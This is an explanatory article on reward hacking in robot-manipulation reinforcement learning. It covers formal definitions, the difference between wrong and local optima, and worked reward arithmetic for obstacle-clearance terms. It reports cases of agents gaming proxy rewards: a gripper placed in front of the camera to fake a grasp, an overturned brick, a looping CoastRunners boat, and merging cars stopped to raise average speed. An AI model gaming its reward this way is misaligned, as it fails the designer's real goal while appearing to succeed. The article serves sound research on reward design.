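# Reward hacking in robot manipulation, and defences that tie training to the real task

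## Policies, rewards and the task a robot is meant to do

Robot manipulation is the use of a robot's arms and grippers to change its surroundings, for example by picking things up, moving them or using them as tools. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the field from the rule-based methods of the late twentieth century to methods that learn the robot's behaviour from data. Two of these learning methods are now widely used. In imitation learning, the robot copies recorded examples of a task. In reinforcement learning, it makes attempts, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward.

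Engineers have to choose a formula for the reward. The true task objective, meaning what the designer wants done, is often awkward to compute at every moment, so they substitute something easier, such as the distance to a goal or a vision model's estimate of progress. This substitute is called a proxy reward. Sometimes a robot gains proxy reward through behaviour that fails the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

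A robot arm might have to reach a goal behind a pillar without touching the pillar. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, simulated a task of this kind with a seven-jointed Franka Panda arm and two pillars. This section uses values from that task to illustrate the terms below.

### States, actions and returns

The state is everything about the robot and the scene that affects what happens next, including the arm's position and speed and the positions of the pillar and the goal. The robot may observe only part of the state. In Hao's main setting, the observation consists of nine numbers that give the position and velocity of the end-effector (the hand end of the arm) and the position of the goal. It doesn't include the pillars, but training can still teach the robot to go around them because their nominal positions are the same in every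 attempt.

An action is one command to the robot, here three numbers that shift the end-effector by at most 5 cm. The policy is the learned rule that maps an observation to an action. It is usually a neural network that outputs $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$. A rollout is one recorded attempt. Hao's rollouts end when the end-effector comes within 3 cm of the goal, or after 100 steps.

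Adding up the rewards in a rollout gives its return. Both the policy and the scene have some randomness in them, so the same policy produces many different rollouts, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout, $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With Hao's value of 0.99, a reward 20 steps away counts for 82% of its original value and a reward 100 steps away for 37%. A bonus for arriving is therefore worth more to a policy that arrives sooner, and the quick route to the goal runs close to the pillar. Other designs encourage speed in other ways. For example, *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses no discount and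 subtracts one point for every step until the task is finished.

### Learning from reward and learning from examples

Most of the reinforcement learning discussed here works by a policy gradient. The training program runs the current policy many times. For each action it estimates the advantage $A_t$, which is how much better the return turned out than the policy's average from that situation. It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

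$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\right]$$

which makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so. If the arm swings left in some attempts and right in others, and the left swings tend to end in a collision penalty, left swings become rarer. The pillar affects this calculation only through the rewards and the rollouts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm Hao uses, adds a limit on how far the policy can move in one update.

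Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, is ordinary supervised learning. It uses no reward, so there is no score for the policy to inflate. A person steers the arm round the pillar a few dozen times, and training then minimises the difference between the policy's action and the person's action at each recorded observation.

Imitation learning's weakness appears when the robot moves by itself. If the hand drifts a centimetre towards the pillar, to a place the demonstrator never went, the policy has no example to copy. Its next error is likely to be larger, and the errors compound. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) cite earlier theory by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell in which the resulting shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length. Reinforcement learning suffers less from this because the policy practises in the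 situations that its own mistakes produce.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The obvious reward for the pillar task is 1 for reaching the goal without a collision and 0 for everything else. This reward is sparse, meaning it is given only on completion. It stays close to the true task objective, but an untrained policy almost never receives it. Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often random actions bring an arm to a target anywhere in its full workspace, with no obstacle present. The rate was 0.1% of attempts for a 2 cm target and rounded to zero for a 1 cm target. At 0.1%, a thousand rollouts contain about one success. The other 999 all have a return of zero, so they don't show which actions are better, and the gradient carries almost no learning signal.

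Even when a robot succeeds, the success does not show which of its earlier actions deserve the credit. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company's announcement of the model that Amin and colleagues describe, gives an example from making espresso. The robot struggles to insert the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into the machine because it had grasped the handle at the wrong angle. A reward at the end of the attempt does not distinguish the bad grasp from the acceptable movements before and after it.

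Engineers therefore add dense terms, which give reward at many or all steps. Weihing and Eivazi compared three rewards for plain reaching: a sparse one, a sparse one with a linear distance term added, and a dense one equal to a constant times $\exp(-20\,d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the target in metres. Policies trained with the exponential reward learned significantly faster and brought the arm closer to the target than those trained with the other two.

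Obstacles call for more terms. A typical reward for the pillar task, put together from the pieces Hao uses, looks like this:

$$r_t = -d_t + \lambda_p \max(0,\, d_{t-1} - d_t) + \lambda_b \mathbf{1}[d_t < \delta] - \lambda_s \Phi_t - \lambda_c c_t - \lambda_\sigma \sigma_t$$

- $d_t$ is the distance from the end-effector to the goal, so the first term charges for every step spent away from it.
- The $\lambda_p$ term pays for progress. It ignores retreats, so a detour that leads away from the goal for a while costs nothing extra here.
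- The $\lambda_b$ term is a single bonus for coming within $\delta$ = 3 cm of the goal.
- $\Phi_t$ penalises low clearance, the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle surface. It is zero beyond 8 cm and climbs to 1 at the pillar's surface. Without it the obstacle part of the reward is the same at 10 cm as at 1 mm, and the cheapest path grazes the pillar.
- $c_t$ is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise.
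- $\sigma_t$ is the squared change in the size of the action since the previous step, which discourages jerky motion.

Hao's full version also has a cost per step and a penalty for going over the top of the pillars.

The weights $\lambda$ set the relative importance of these terms, and the task itself does not determine them. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) describes a similar reward for an arm and calculates that each active obstacle-proximity term cancels the reward for 2 cm of progress towards the goal. The penalty balances closeness against progress, so it does not rule out going near an obstacle. A policy scores well by brushing past the pillar if the weight is too small, and may score best by staying where it is if the weight is too large.

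*AtomicRL* (2026) reports that dense rewards speed up learning while successes are rare, but can later dilute the signal from final success and pull training towards local gains. When the dense reward estimates progress from camera images, the policy can also drift towards states that look right but are not successes, as *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes. Partly for such reasons, many recent projects have gone back to sparse rewards, as *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. One way to make a sparse reward usable is to start with a policy that already succeeds some of the time.

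### Diffusion policies, VLA models and reinforcement learning after imitation

Two kinds of policy commonly provide that start. A diffusion policy begins with random noise and refines it, over several passes, into a short sequence of actions that suits the current observation. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and showed that it copes well with demonstrations that differ. If half the demonstrators pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages them steers into the pillar. In the paper's block-pushing test, the diffusion policy learned both demonstrated routes and kept to one of them in each rollout.

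A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* that nearly all leading VLA models build on a vision-language model already trained on internet data. Some output actions as discrete tokens, as a language model outputs words, and others produce continuous motion using diffusion or a related technique, flow matching.

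Developers usually train both kinds by imitation first. They add reinforcement learning afterwards partly because errors compound, and partly because demonstrations take human labour and eventually stop improving performance. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, Liu and colleagues gave a VLA model up to 64,000 demonstrations and saw performance level off at about 16,000. A copy trained by reinforcement learning matched that level under familiar conditions and did 42.6% better with unseen objects and tables. The demonstrations came from a motion-planning program, so performance might level off at a different point with human data. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues also cite scarce demonstrations and weak generalisation as motives, and they train on outcome rewards. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) adds precision as a motive, since picking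 up a screwdriver may be easy but aligning it quickly with a tiny screw is much harder.

Results on physical robots point the same way. Amin and colleagues roughly halved the failure rate on their hardest tasks, which included espresso making and folding varied laundry. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, took a VLA model through imitation until it succeeded about 40% of the time or more, then applied reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. Over eight tasks the average rose from 20.5 successes in 30 trials to 30 in 30, after about 19 minutes of robot practice per task. A person could take over the controls during training, but in a follow-up test the method also reached 30 in 30 without that help, only more slowly. (Thirty clean trials on a task still leave room for a true failure rate of nearly 10%.)

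The 40% threshold makes sparse rewards usable. At that success rate, a batch of ten rollouts nearly always contains both successes and failures, so a reward of 0 or 1 is enough to tell better actions from worse ones. The drawback is that the policy's behaviour depends on a reward again, which it did not under pure imitation.

### Reward, success rate and the designer's aim

The reward that training maximises, the success rate that an experimenter measures, and what the designer wants are different things, though they are easy to confuse. In the pillar task, the reward is the weighted sum above. The success rate is the share of rollouts that pass a success check, which tests whether the robot completed the task. Hao's check is that the end-effector reached the goal without a collision. The designer presumably wants an arm that reaches the goal promptly, hits nothing, and keeps working if the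 pillar is a little thicker than expected.

The choice of weights alone can make reward and success rate diverge. Suppose, in the formula above, that $\lambda_p$ = 10 and the bonus is 5 (both values are made up). An arm that shuttles between 4 cm and 9 cm from the goal, well clear of the pillars, earns 0.5 on each approach and loses 0.13 to the distance penalty per cycle. The smoothness term subtracts nothing, because the size of the action never changes. Over 100 steps, discounted at 0.99, the arm earns about 12 points without ever reaching the goal, while going straight in from 4 cm earns between 5 and 6. This form of reward allows that failure, but it did not happen in Hao's experiments, where the trained policies do reach the goal.

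A success rate can also fail to measure what the designer wants. Hao's collision test compares only the end-effector's position with the pillars, so it would miss a collision between the elbow and a pillar. Weihing and Eivazi make the general point that controlling only the end-effector cannot prevent collisions by the elbow or other links, and they sum their obstacle penalty over all the arm's links.

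In Dong and colleagues' cube-picking task on a real robot, the reward depends only on whether the gripper rises above a set height while partly closed, which normally means that it is holding something. As written, the rule would also reward an empty gripper that rose partly closed. The automatic checks were more than 95% accurate, and for the final trials a person judged success instead. If the same rule had supplied both the reward and the reported success rate, a policy that exploited a flaw in it would have scored well on both.

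Sometimes the remedy is a stricter check. In Amin and colleagues' standard shirt-folding task, the robot must fold and stack a garment within 200 seconds. For a separate experiment, they also required the collar to face up, and started each attempt from a position in which the existing policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the policy met the stricter standard 97% of the time. Whoever wanted the shirt folded had presumably always cared about the collar, but no reward depended on it until the check included it.

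A success rate leaves out much of how a policy performs, even when the check for success is sound. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations also report completion time, precision, recovery from failures, human interventions and safety incidents. For the pillar task, they should probably also report the smallest clearance in each rollout, measured over the whole arm, because a policy that always clears the pillar by only a millimetre still has a success rate of 100%.

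## What counts as reward hacking in manipulation

Researchers disagree about how badly a policy must fail the task before its behaviour counts as reward hacking, and about whether merely getting stuck should count. Two formal definitions set the boundary differently.

The table below gives made-up scores for five policies in a task where an arm must place a red brick on a blue one. The success rate serves as the true return. Proxy A mistakenly rewards an overturned brick as if the arm had lifted it. Proxy B is the same reward without this flaw.

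| Policy | Success rate | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, cloned from demonstrations | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| Careful stacker | 97% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast stacker | 95% | 70 | 70 |
| Brick flipper | 0% | 90 | 10 |
| Motionless arm | 0% | 20 | 20 |

### Any reversal between two policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies two at a time. A proxy is hackable if the set of possible policies contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

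$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. Ties are allowed.

Proxy A is clearly hackable, since the brick flipper outscores both stackers. Proxy B is also hackable, because the fast stacker outscores the careful one despite succeeding slightly less often, though few designers would complain about that.

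A reward can leave out part of the task without being hackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because switching to a set of rooms that earns more of this reward never lowers the true value. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

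That robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. If policies may also choose their actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is provably unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward there times the discounted number of visits, so it is linear in the visit counts. The return under each reward therefore rises fastest in one fixed direction in the space of visit counts. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The same is true among policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, because small changes are still possible among them.

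The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions, whereas a robot arm moves continuously. Even so, a weighted sum of distances and penalties is very unlikely to rank every policy as the designer would, so nearly all manipulation rewards are probably hackable in this sense. The authors concede that the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that training would never encounter, and they describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking".

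### Worse than the policy one started with

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, judge a proxy relative to a base policy, such as one cloned from demonstrations. They first require the proxy to be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R}(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_{R}}\right] = r > 0$$

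Here $\tilde{R}$ is the proxy reward and $R$ is the true reward. The distribution $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the share of time the base policy spends on each state and action, with later steps discounted. $J$ is the average reward under a policy's own distribution, and the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations. The condition excludes rewards nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

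Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

A proxy is hackable if this holds for a policy that is optimal on the proxy. If both proxies in the table meet the correlation condition, proxy A is hackable, because its best policy succeeds 0% of the time and the starting policy succeeds 50% of the time, while proxy B is not, because its best policy succeeds 95% of the time. This definition matches ordinary judgement better, and later papers have adopted it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), one of those papers, describes it as less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues.

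The correlation condition cannot distinguish proxy A from proxy B. The starting policy never overturns a brick, so the two proxies agree in every state it visits and have the same correlation with the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the condition does not limit how low the true reward can be in states the base policy never visits.

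Whether a policy counts as reward hacking also depends on the choice of base policy. If training starts from random weights, the natural base policy never stacks a brick. Its true reward is then always zero, so the correlation is undefined and no later policy can do worse. The definition therefore works well for a VLA model that already succeeds 40% of the time, but poorly for an arm that learns from scratch. It also excludes a policy that improves from 50% to only 60% success because of a flaw in the reward, when 95% was possible.

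### Wrong optimum or local optimum

Training does not always find the best policy for its reward. Suppose someone trains a policy on proxy B and gets the motionless arm. That policy succeeds less often than the starting policy, so this counts as reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, even though proxy B is not hackable. The failure was in the training, since proxy B was adequate and would have given the fast stacker 70 points, compared with 20 for the motionless arm.

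With proxy A, by contrast, the problem is the reward itself. It has a wrong optimum, meaning that the policy that scores highest on the proxy fails the task. The motionless arm under proxy B is a local optimum, a poor policy where training gets stuck even though another policy would score higher. Scoring the failing policy and a competent one with the same proxy shows which problem has occurred. The optimum is wrong if the failing policy scores higher, and training got stuck if the competent one does.

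The arm in the earlier pillar example was at a wrong optimum because it earned 12 points by moving back and forth, when going straight to the goal earned 5 or 6. The boat in the racing game CoastRunners, one of the best-known cases of reward hacking, was also at a wrong optimum. It circled a lagoon hitting targets that reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way*, 2026). That was more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

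The literature often calls both failures reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) lists among earlier cases of reward hacking Atari agents that loop through a "sub-optimal trajectory" for a small repeated reward. Those agents were stuck, since a better score was available. Skalse and colleagues also note that some reported examples are not optimal on the proxy reward. They count this in favour of their own definition, because training does not reliably find the optimum.

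The two failures need different fixes. Better exploration, easier starting positions or demonstrations can get a policy out of a local optimum, but they don't fix a reward whose optimum is the wrong behaviour. Even a policy that starts from perfect demonstrations will abandon them for the higher-scoring failure if the optimiser is good enough and nothing constrains it. The designer has to change the reward, rule out the behaviour, or keep the policy close to behaviour that is known to work. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true return for the last approach.

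The test needs a competent policy for comparison, such as a scripted controller or a person steering the arm. Both policies must be scored with the same reward weights, discount factor and episode length. The result also depends on which policies are compared. If a competent policy outscores the failing one, the failing one is not the best, but some undiscovered failure might outscore both. If the failing policy scores higher, a quicker competent policy might still beat it. A tie is best treated as a wrong optimum, because doing the task properly earns no extra reward.

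Published accounts rarely give both scores. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives them for a simulated walking humanoid. After Bora removed a penalty on turning the waist, the robot held its waist at the 45° limit on every step. It received a reward of 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected policy, and fell less often. This looks like a wrong optimum, but the correction changed the reward formula, so the rewards may not be strictly comparable.

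Another fault in the same robot shows that a wrong optimum can be mild. When the robot was commanded to stand still, its reward for matching the commanded speed was $\exp(-v^2/\sigma^2)$, where $v$ is the actual speed and $\sigma$ = 0.5. This curve is flat at zero, so any small advantage from stepping forward outweighs the lost reward. At 0.2 m/s the robot still collected 85% of the maximum, and it crept forward whenever it should have stood still. Adding a penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

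### A hand in front of the camera

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on a reward learned from human judgements. A person compared pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices and used reinforcement learning to maximise it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

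OpenAI gives no scores for this case, but the test can still be applied roughly. If the raters could not tell the fake grasp from a real one, the learned reward was about the same for both. Holding a hand in front of a camera is much easier than grasping, so the robot would learn to do that first and gain no reward by switching to a real grasp. That makes the fake grasp a wrong optimum, or at best a tie. The remedy fits this reading, because the researchers kept the training method and added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

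### An overturned brick

The block-flipping arm comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), in which a simulated Jaco arm had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 150 steps. The paper briefly mentions that the arm turned the brick over because the grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick". A later account, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), identifies this point as the bottom face and attributes the flip to a misspecified task rather than to the learning algorithm.

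The published reward makes the case less clear-cut. It gives 0.25 per step while the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1.00 per step once the bricks are stacked. An arm that collected the grasping reward on all 150 steps would earn 37.5, whereas Popov and colleagues report that policies with an average return above 100 stack the bricks reliably. With these values, a flipper earns much less than a competent stacker, so flipping is a local optimum of the full reward. Flipping is a wrong optimum only of the grasping term, which rewards an overturned brick as much as a lifted one, and probably sooner. Popov and colleagues encountered the problem while they were still designing the reward and don't report the values they were using then, so we can't tell whether flipping was also only a local optimum at that stage. Correcting the reference point removes the behaviour in either case.

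The paper describes another failure that is easier to classify. One arm held its brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. If the gap lasts nine steps, the arm loses 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 points. It then gains an extra 0.75 points for each step the bricks stay stacked, so three steps make up the loss. Under the published values, holding the brick is therefore only a local optimum, unless the episode is almost over.

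An experiment in the same paper supports that reading. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, arms that started with both bricks on the table slowly learned to grasp but did not learn to stack. When some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper, some of the resulting policies solved the whole task under the same reward, so the reward cannot have been what prevented the others from solving it.

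### An arm that stands still

An arm that stands still to save energy can be either kind of failure, depending on the reward values. Suppose finishing the task earns 10 points, each step of movement subtracts 0.05, and an attempt takes 100 steps. Without discounting, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time averages 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 points. Standing still earns 0, so it is only a local optimum.

Training can still easily end with a policy that stands still. A policy early in training that succeeds in 1% of attempts has an average return of 0.1 − 5 = −4.9, and moving beats standing still only once the success rate passes 50%. Until then, the most reliable way to raise the return is to move less. If the movement penalty is 0.2 per step instead, the competent policy's return is −10.5. Standing still is then the optimum even though it fails the task, so no amount of exploration would help.

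The discount factor can also change whether standing still earns more than doing the task. With the original cost of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the competent policy's return is about 0.3, which still beats standing still. With a discount factor of 0.98, its return is about −0.9, which is worse than standing still, because the bonus arrives at the end and shrinks more than the costs do. A designer who lowers the discount factor to speed up learning could therefore turn a training problem into a reward problem without changing the reward formula. Experiments are needed to determine which problem leaves real arms motionless, and those mostly concern curricula.

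### Simulator bugs and wrongly learned goals

Some failures look like reward hacking but have a different cause. In one group, the reward is reasonable but the simulator is faulty. Pan and colleagues rewarded an agent in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on. Dharna and colleagues describe agents playing hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, the physics engine that Popov and colleagues also used. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

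A policy that exploits a simulator bug may well outscore one that does the task, so comparing proxy scores in the simulator would make the reward function's optimum look wrong even when the simulator is at fault. For a robot arm, the natural further check is to run the policy with the same reward function on hardware or in a different physics engine. If the reward collapses there, the simulator was at fault. If the reward stays high while the task fails, the reward function was at fault. An overturned brick, for example, would earn the same high reward on a real table.

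Dharna and colleagues note that the line between a flawed reward and an environment bug is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together specify the task. In one case, agents in a StarCraft II battle left the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought well. Dharna and colleagues class this as an environment bug because the designers fixed it by changing the boundary rules. They would have classed it as a flaw in the reward if the designers had instead penalised leaving the area.

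In another group of failures, the reward and simulator are both sound, but the policy has learned behaviour that works only under training conditions. Hao's arm, for example, does not observe the pillars. If someone moved a pillar, the arm might hit it, and the training reward would correctly apply a collision penalty. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separates such cases by giving each test environment a performance function that the agent cannot see. It classes a problem as one of specification if that function differs from the reward, and as one of robustness if the two agree. The equivalent for an arm is to score its failed attempts with the training reward. A low score means that the reward was right and the policy generalised badly, so more varied training conditions are the likelier remedy. An arm that picks up the wrong object could belong in either category,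 depending on whether the reward distinguishes between the objects.

### More capable agents

A better optimiser is more likely to escape a local optimum, but this also makes it more likely to find an optimum the designer did not intend. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that a very good algorithm might exploit a small error that a weaker one would miss. Pan and colleagues tested this idea systematically by building nine faulty proxies across four simulated settings (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and Riverraid) and mainly varying the size of the policy network. Five of the proxies led to a drop in true reward, which was abrupt in four cases.

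In one traffic setting, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for average speed, although the real goal was short commutes. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Above a certain size, networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway then never had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the passengers on the slip road were stuck. Stopping earned more reward than merging, and the small networks merged only because they had not found this strategy. A flawed reward can therefore go unnoticed until the optimiser gets better at escaping local optima.

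With four of the nine proxies, greater capability did not lower the true reward. In Riverraid, larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more of the game's own points, which served as the true reward.

Later work gives stronger evidence that reward hacking occurs than that it increases with network size. Laidlaw and colleagues reused three of the settings and compared policies trained on the proxy alone with sensible base policies. The median true return was about −2,300 for the base policy and −57,400 for the proxy-trained policies in traffic, −72,600 and −599,000 in insulin dosing, and −12.3 and −29.6 in pandemic policy. Their experiments varied the type and strength of regularisation, not network size, so they don't show whether larger networks hack more.

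The two papers also differ on whether the correlation between proxy and true rewards can give warning of hacking. Pan and colleagues compared total rewards over 30 rollouts and found a positive correlation in most of the cases where hacking occurred. It was weaker after training than near the start, but still high. Laidlaw and colleagues looked at individual states and actions, and found that the correlation broke down once training had optimised the proxy. Both results suggest that a good correlation early in training doesn't rule out hacking later.

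Broader surveys of reward hacking are weaker evidence than their size suggests. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. They report that the density of the reward and its alignment with the true objective both affect how often hacking occurs. However, experts labelled only 2,156 of the episodes. For the rest, they counted an episode as hacking when at least three of their own six detectors flagged it, a method they acknowledge is circular. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts from across machine learning and argue that large pretrained models have not removed the problem. These accounts show that reward hacking recurs, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

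None of the settings used by Pan and colleagues involves a robot arm. The camera and brick cases do involve manipulation, but each is a single observation made with methods nearly ten years old, and neither includes the proxy score of a competent policy. Anyone with demonstrations of the task can easily get that score by running the reward function over them, then compare it with the trained policy's total.

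## Rewards for keeping away from obstacles

Some rewards are simple enough that we can compare the scores of a failing policy and a competent one by hand. Rewards for clearance are a useful example because they can go wrong in opposite ways. If the reward for distance from obstacles is too large, the arm scores highest by abandoning the task, but if the reward only penalises collisions, the arm learns to pass within millimetres of the obstacle.

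### When retreat earns more than the task

Suppose an attempt at the pillar task lasts at most 100 steps. Reaching the goal earns a bonus of 10 points and ends the attempt, and every step earns 1 point per metre of clearance. One policy reaches the goal in 20 steps at an average clearance of 0.15 m, which earns 20 × 0.15 + 10 = 13 points. Another backs away to 0.50 m from the nearest pillar and stays there, which earns 100 × 0.50 = 50 points if we ignore the time spent backing away.

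Capping the clearance reward can make completing the task earn more than retreating, but only if the completion bonus is large enough. If the designer needs no more than 8 cm of clearance, the reward can stop rising there, and retreating then earns only 100 × 0.08 = 8. The path to the goal sometimes comes closer than 8 cm to obstacles, so suppose its capped clearance averages 0.06 m. Completing the task then earns 20 × 0.06 + 10 = 11.2, more than retreating. With a bonus of 5 instead of 10, it would earn 6.2, less than retreating.

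A third version penalises the arm when its clearance is less than 8 cm and gives no reward for clearance itself. Retreating scores 0. The path to the goal is 0.02 m short of the required clearance on average, so it loses 0.4 points and scores 9.6, or 4.6 with the smaller bonus. The table compares the three versions, where $\ell$ is clearance in metres.

| Clearance term at each step | Retreat | Task, bonus of 10 | Task, bonus of 5 | Bonus at which the two tie |
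|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped reward, $\ell$ | 50 | 13 | 8 | 47 |
| Capped reward, $\min(\ell, 0.08)$ | 8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Shortfall penalty, $-\max(0, 0.08 - \ell)$ | 0 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The last column follows from a general condition. If the attempt can last $T$ steps and the task takes $n$, the task scores higher than retreat when its bonus $B$ satisfies

$$B > T\,r_{\text{away}} - n\,r_{\text{path}}$$

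where $r_{\text{away}}$ is what the clearance term pays per step in retreat and $r_{\text{path}}$ is what it pays on average along the path to the goal. The cap helps by lowering $r_{\text{away}}$ from 0.50 to 0.08.

The sign of the term matters because it changes how much the arm gains by finishing early. The capped reward is 0.08 higher than the shortfall penalty at every step, so at any single step the two rank the arm's positions identically. But the arm collects that extra 0.08 only while the attempt continues. If it reaches the goal after 20 steps, it misses the extra reward for the remaining 80, a total of 6.4 points. Its lead is therefore 3.2 points under the capped reward, compared with 9.6 under the shortfall penalty.

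Longer episodes make the problem worse. With a bonus of 10, the uncapped reward favours retreat when attempts can last more than 26 steps, and the capped reward favours it when they can last more than 140. An engineer using the capped reward who raised the time limit from 100 to 150 steps to help a slow arm would therefore make retreat the optimum without changing the reward formula. Under the shortfall penalty, $r_{\text{away}}$ is zero, so the time limit doesn't affect whether the reward favours retreat.

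The rule for ending an attempt matters just as much, because a positive reward per step is dangerous mainly when success stops it. If attempts always ran for 100 steps, the arm could reach the goal, move clear of the pillars and keep collecting reward. Under the capped reward it would then earn 17.6 points, compared with 8 for retreating, the same 9.6-point lead as under the shortfall penalty.

Negative rewards create the opposite problem, because a policy can gain by ending the attempt early. In Hao's preliminary runs, a collision ended the attempt, and the policy trained without a proximity penalty came to collide every time. At each step, that reward subtracts the remaining distance to the goal plus 0.05, so an early crash spares a struggling policy many later penalties. That may explain the collisions, although Hao does not analyse them. Colliding every time was probably a local optimum.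 When collisions did not end the attempt, policies trained on the same reward terms averaged a return of about 3.3, whereas a crash on the way to the goal would score below zero.

Under the uncapped reward, an arm that could keep track of time would score more than by retreating if it waited at 0.50 m for 80 steps and then did the task. It would earn 53 points and pass the success check while wasting most of the attempt. A policy like Hao's, which has no memory and does not observe the time, can't time its departure, so it earns the most by retreating, which is the wrong behaviour. Under the shortfall penalty, waiting earns nothing, and even a small penalty per step makes it best to start at once.

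Discounting makes retreat less attractive because it shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, retreat under the uncapped reward earns about 32 points and the task about 11, so retreat still earns more. Under the capped reward with a bonus of 5, the two are almost equal, at 5.1 for retreat and 5.2 for the task.

Even the shortfall penalty fails if its weight is too high. At a weight of 25, the arm loses 10 points on the way to the goal, which cancels the bonus. At any higher weight, it scores highest by staying away from the goal.

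### Retreat in practice

Several published rewards for robot arms use a bounded penalty, though their descriptions sometimes suggest otherwise. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* uses a penalty that applies only within 10 cm of an obstacle, but describes one of its two objectives as maximising the distance between the end-effector and the obstacles. Taken literally, that objective would be an uncapped reward.

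*Whole-Body Control of a Mobile Manipulator using End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a different way to limit the term, for an arm on a mobile base. Its penalty is zero at a threshold distance and grows linearly as the base gets closer to an obstacle, but it applies per metre driven, not per step. The robot therefore gets no reward or penalty from this term while it waits, wherever the base stands.

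The retreat follows from the arithmetic above, but there appears to be no published run in which a manipulation policy rewarded for its distance from obstacles gave up its task. One reason may be the use of bounded penalties. Another may be that an engineer who sees an arm back away during tuning is likely to change a weight and carry on, and papers usually describe only the final reward.

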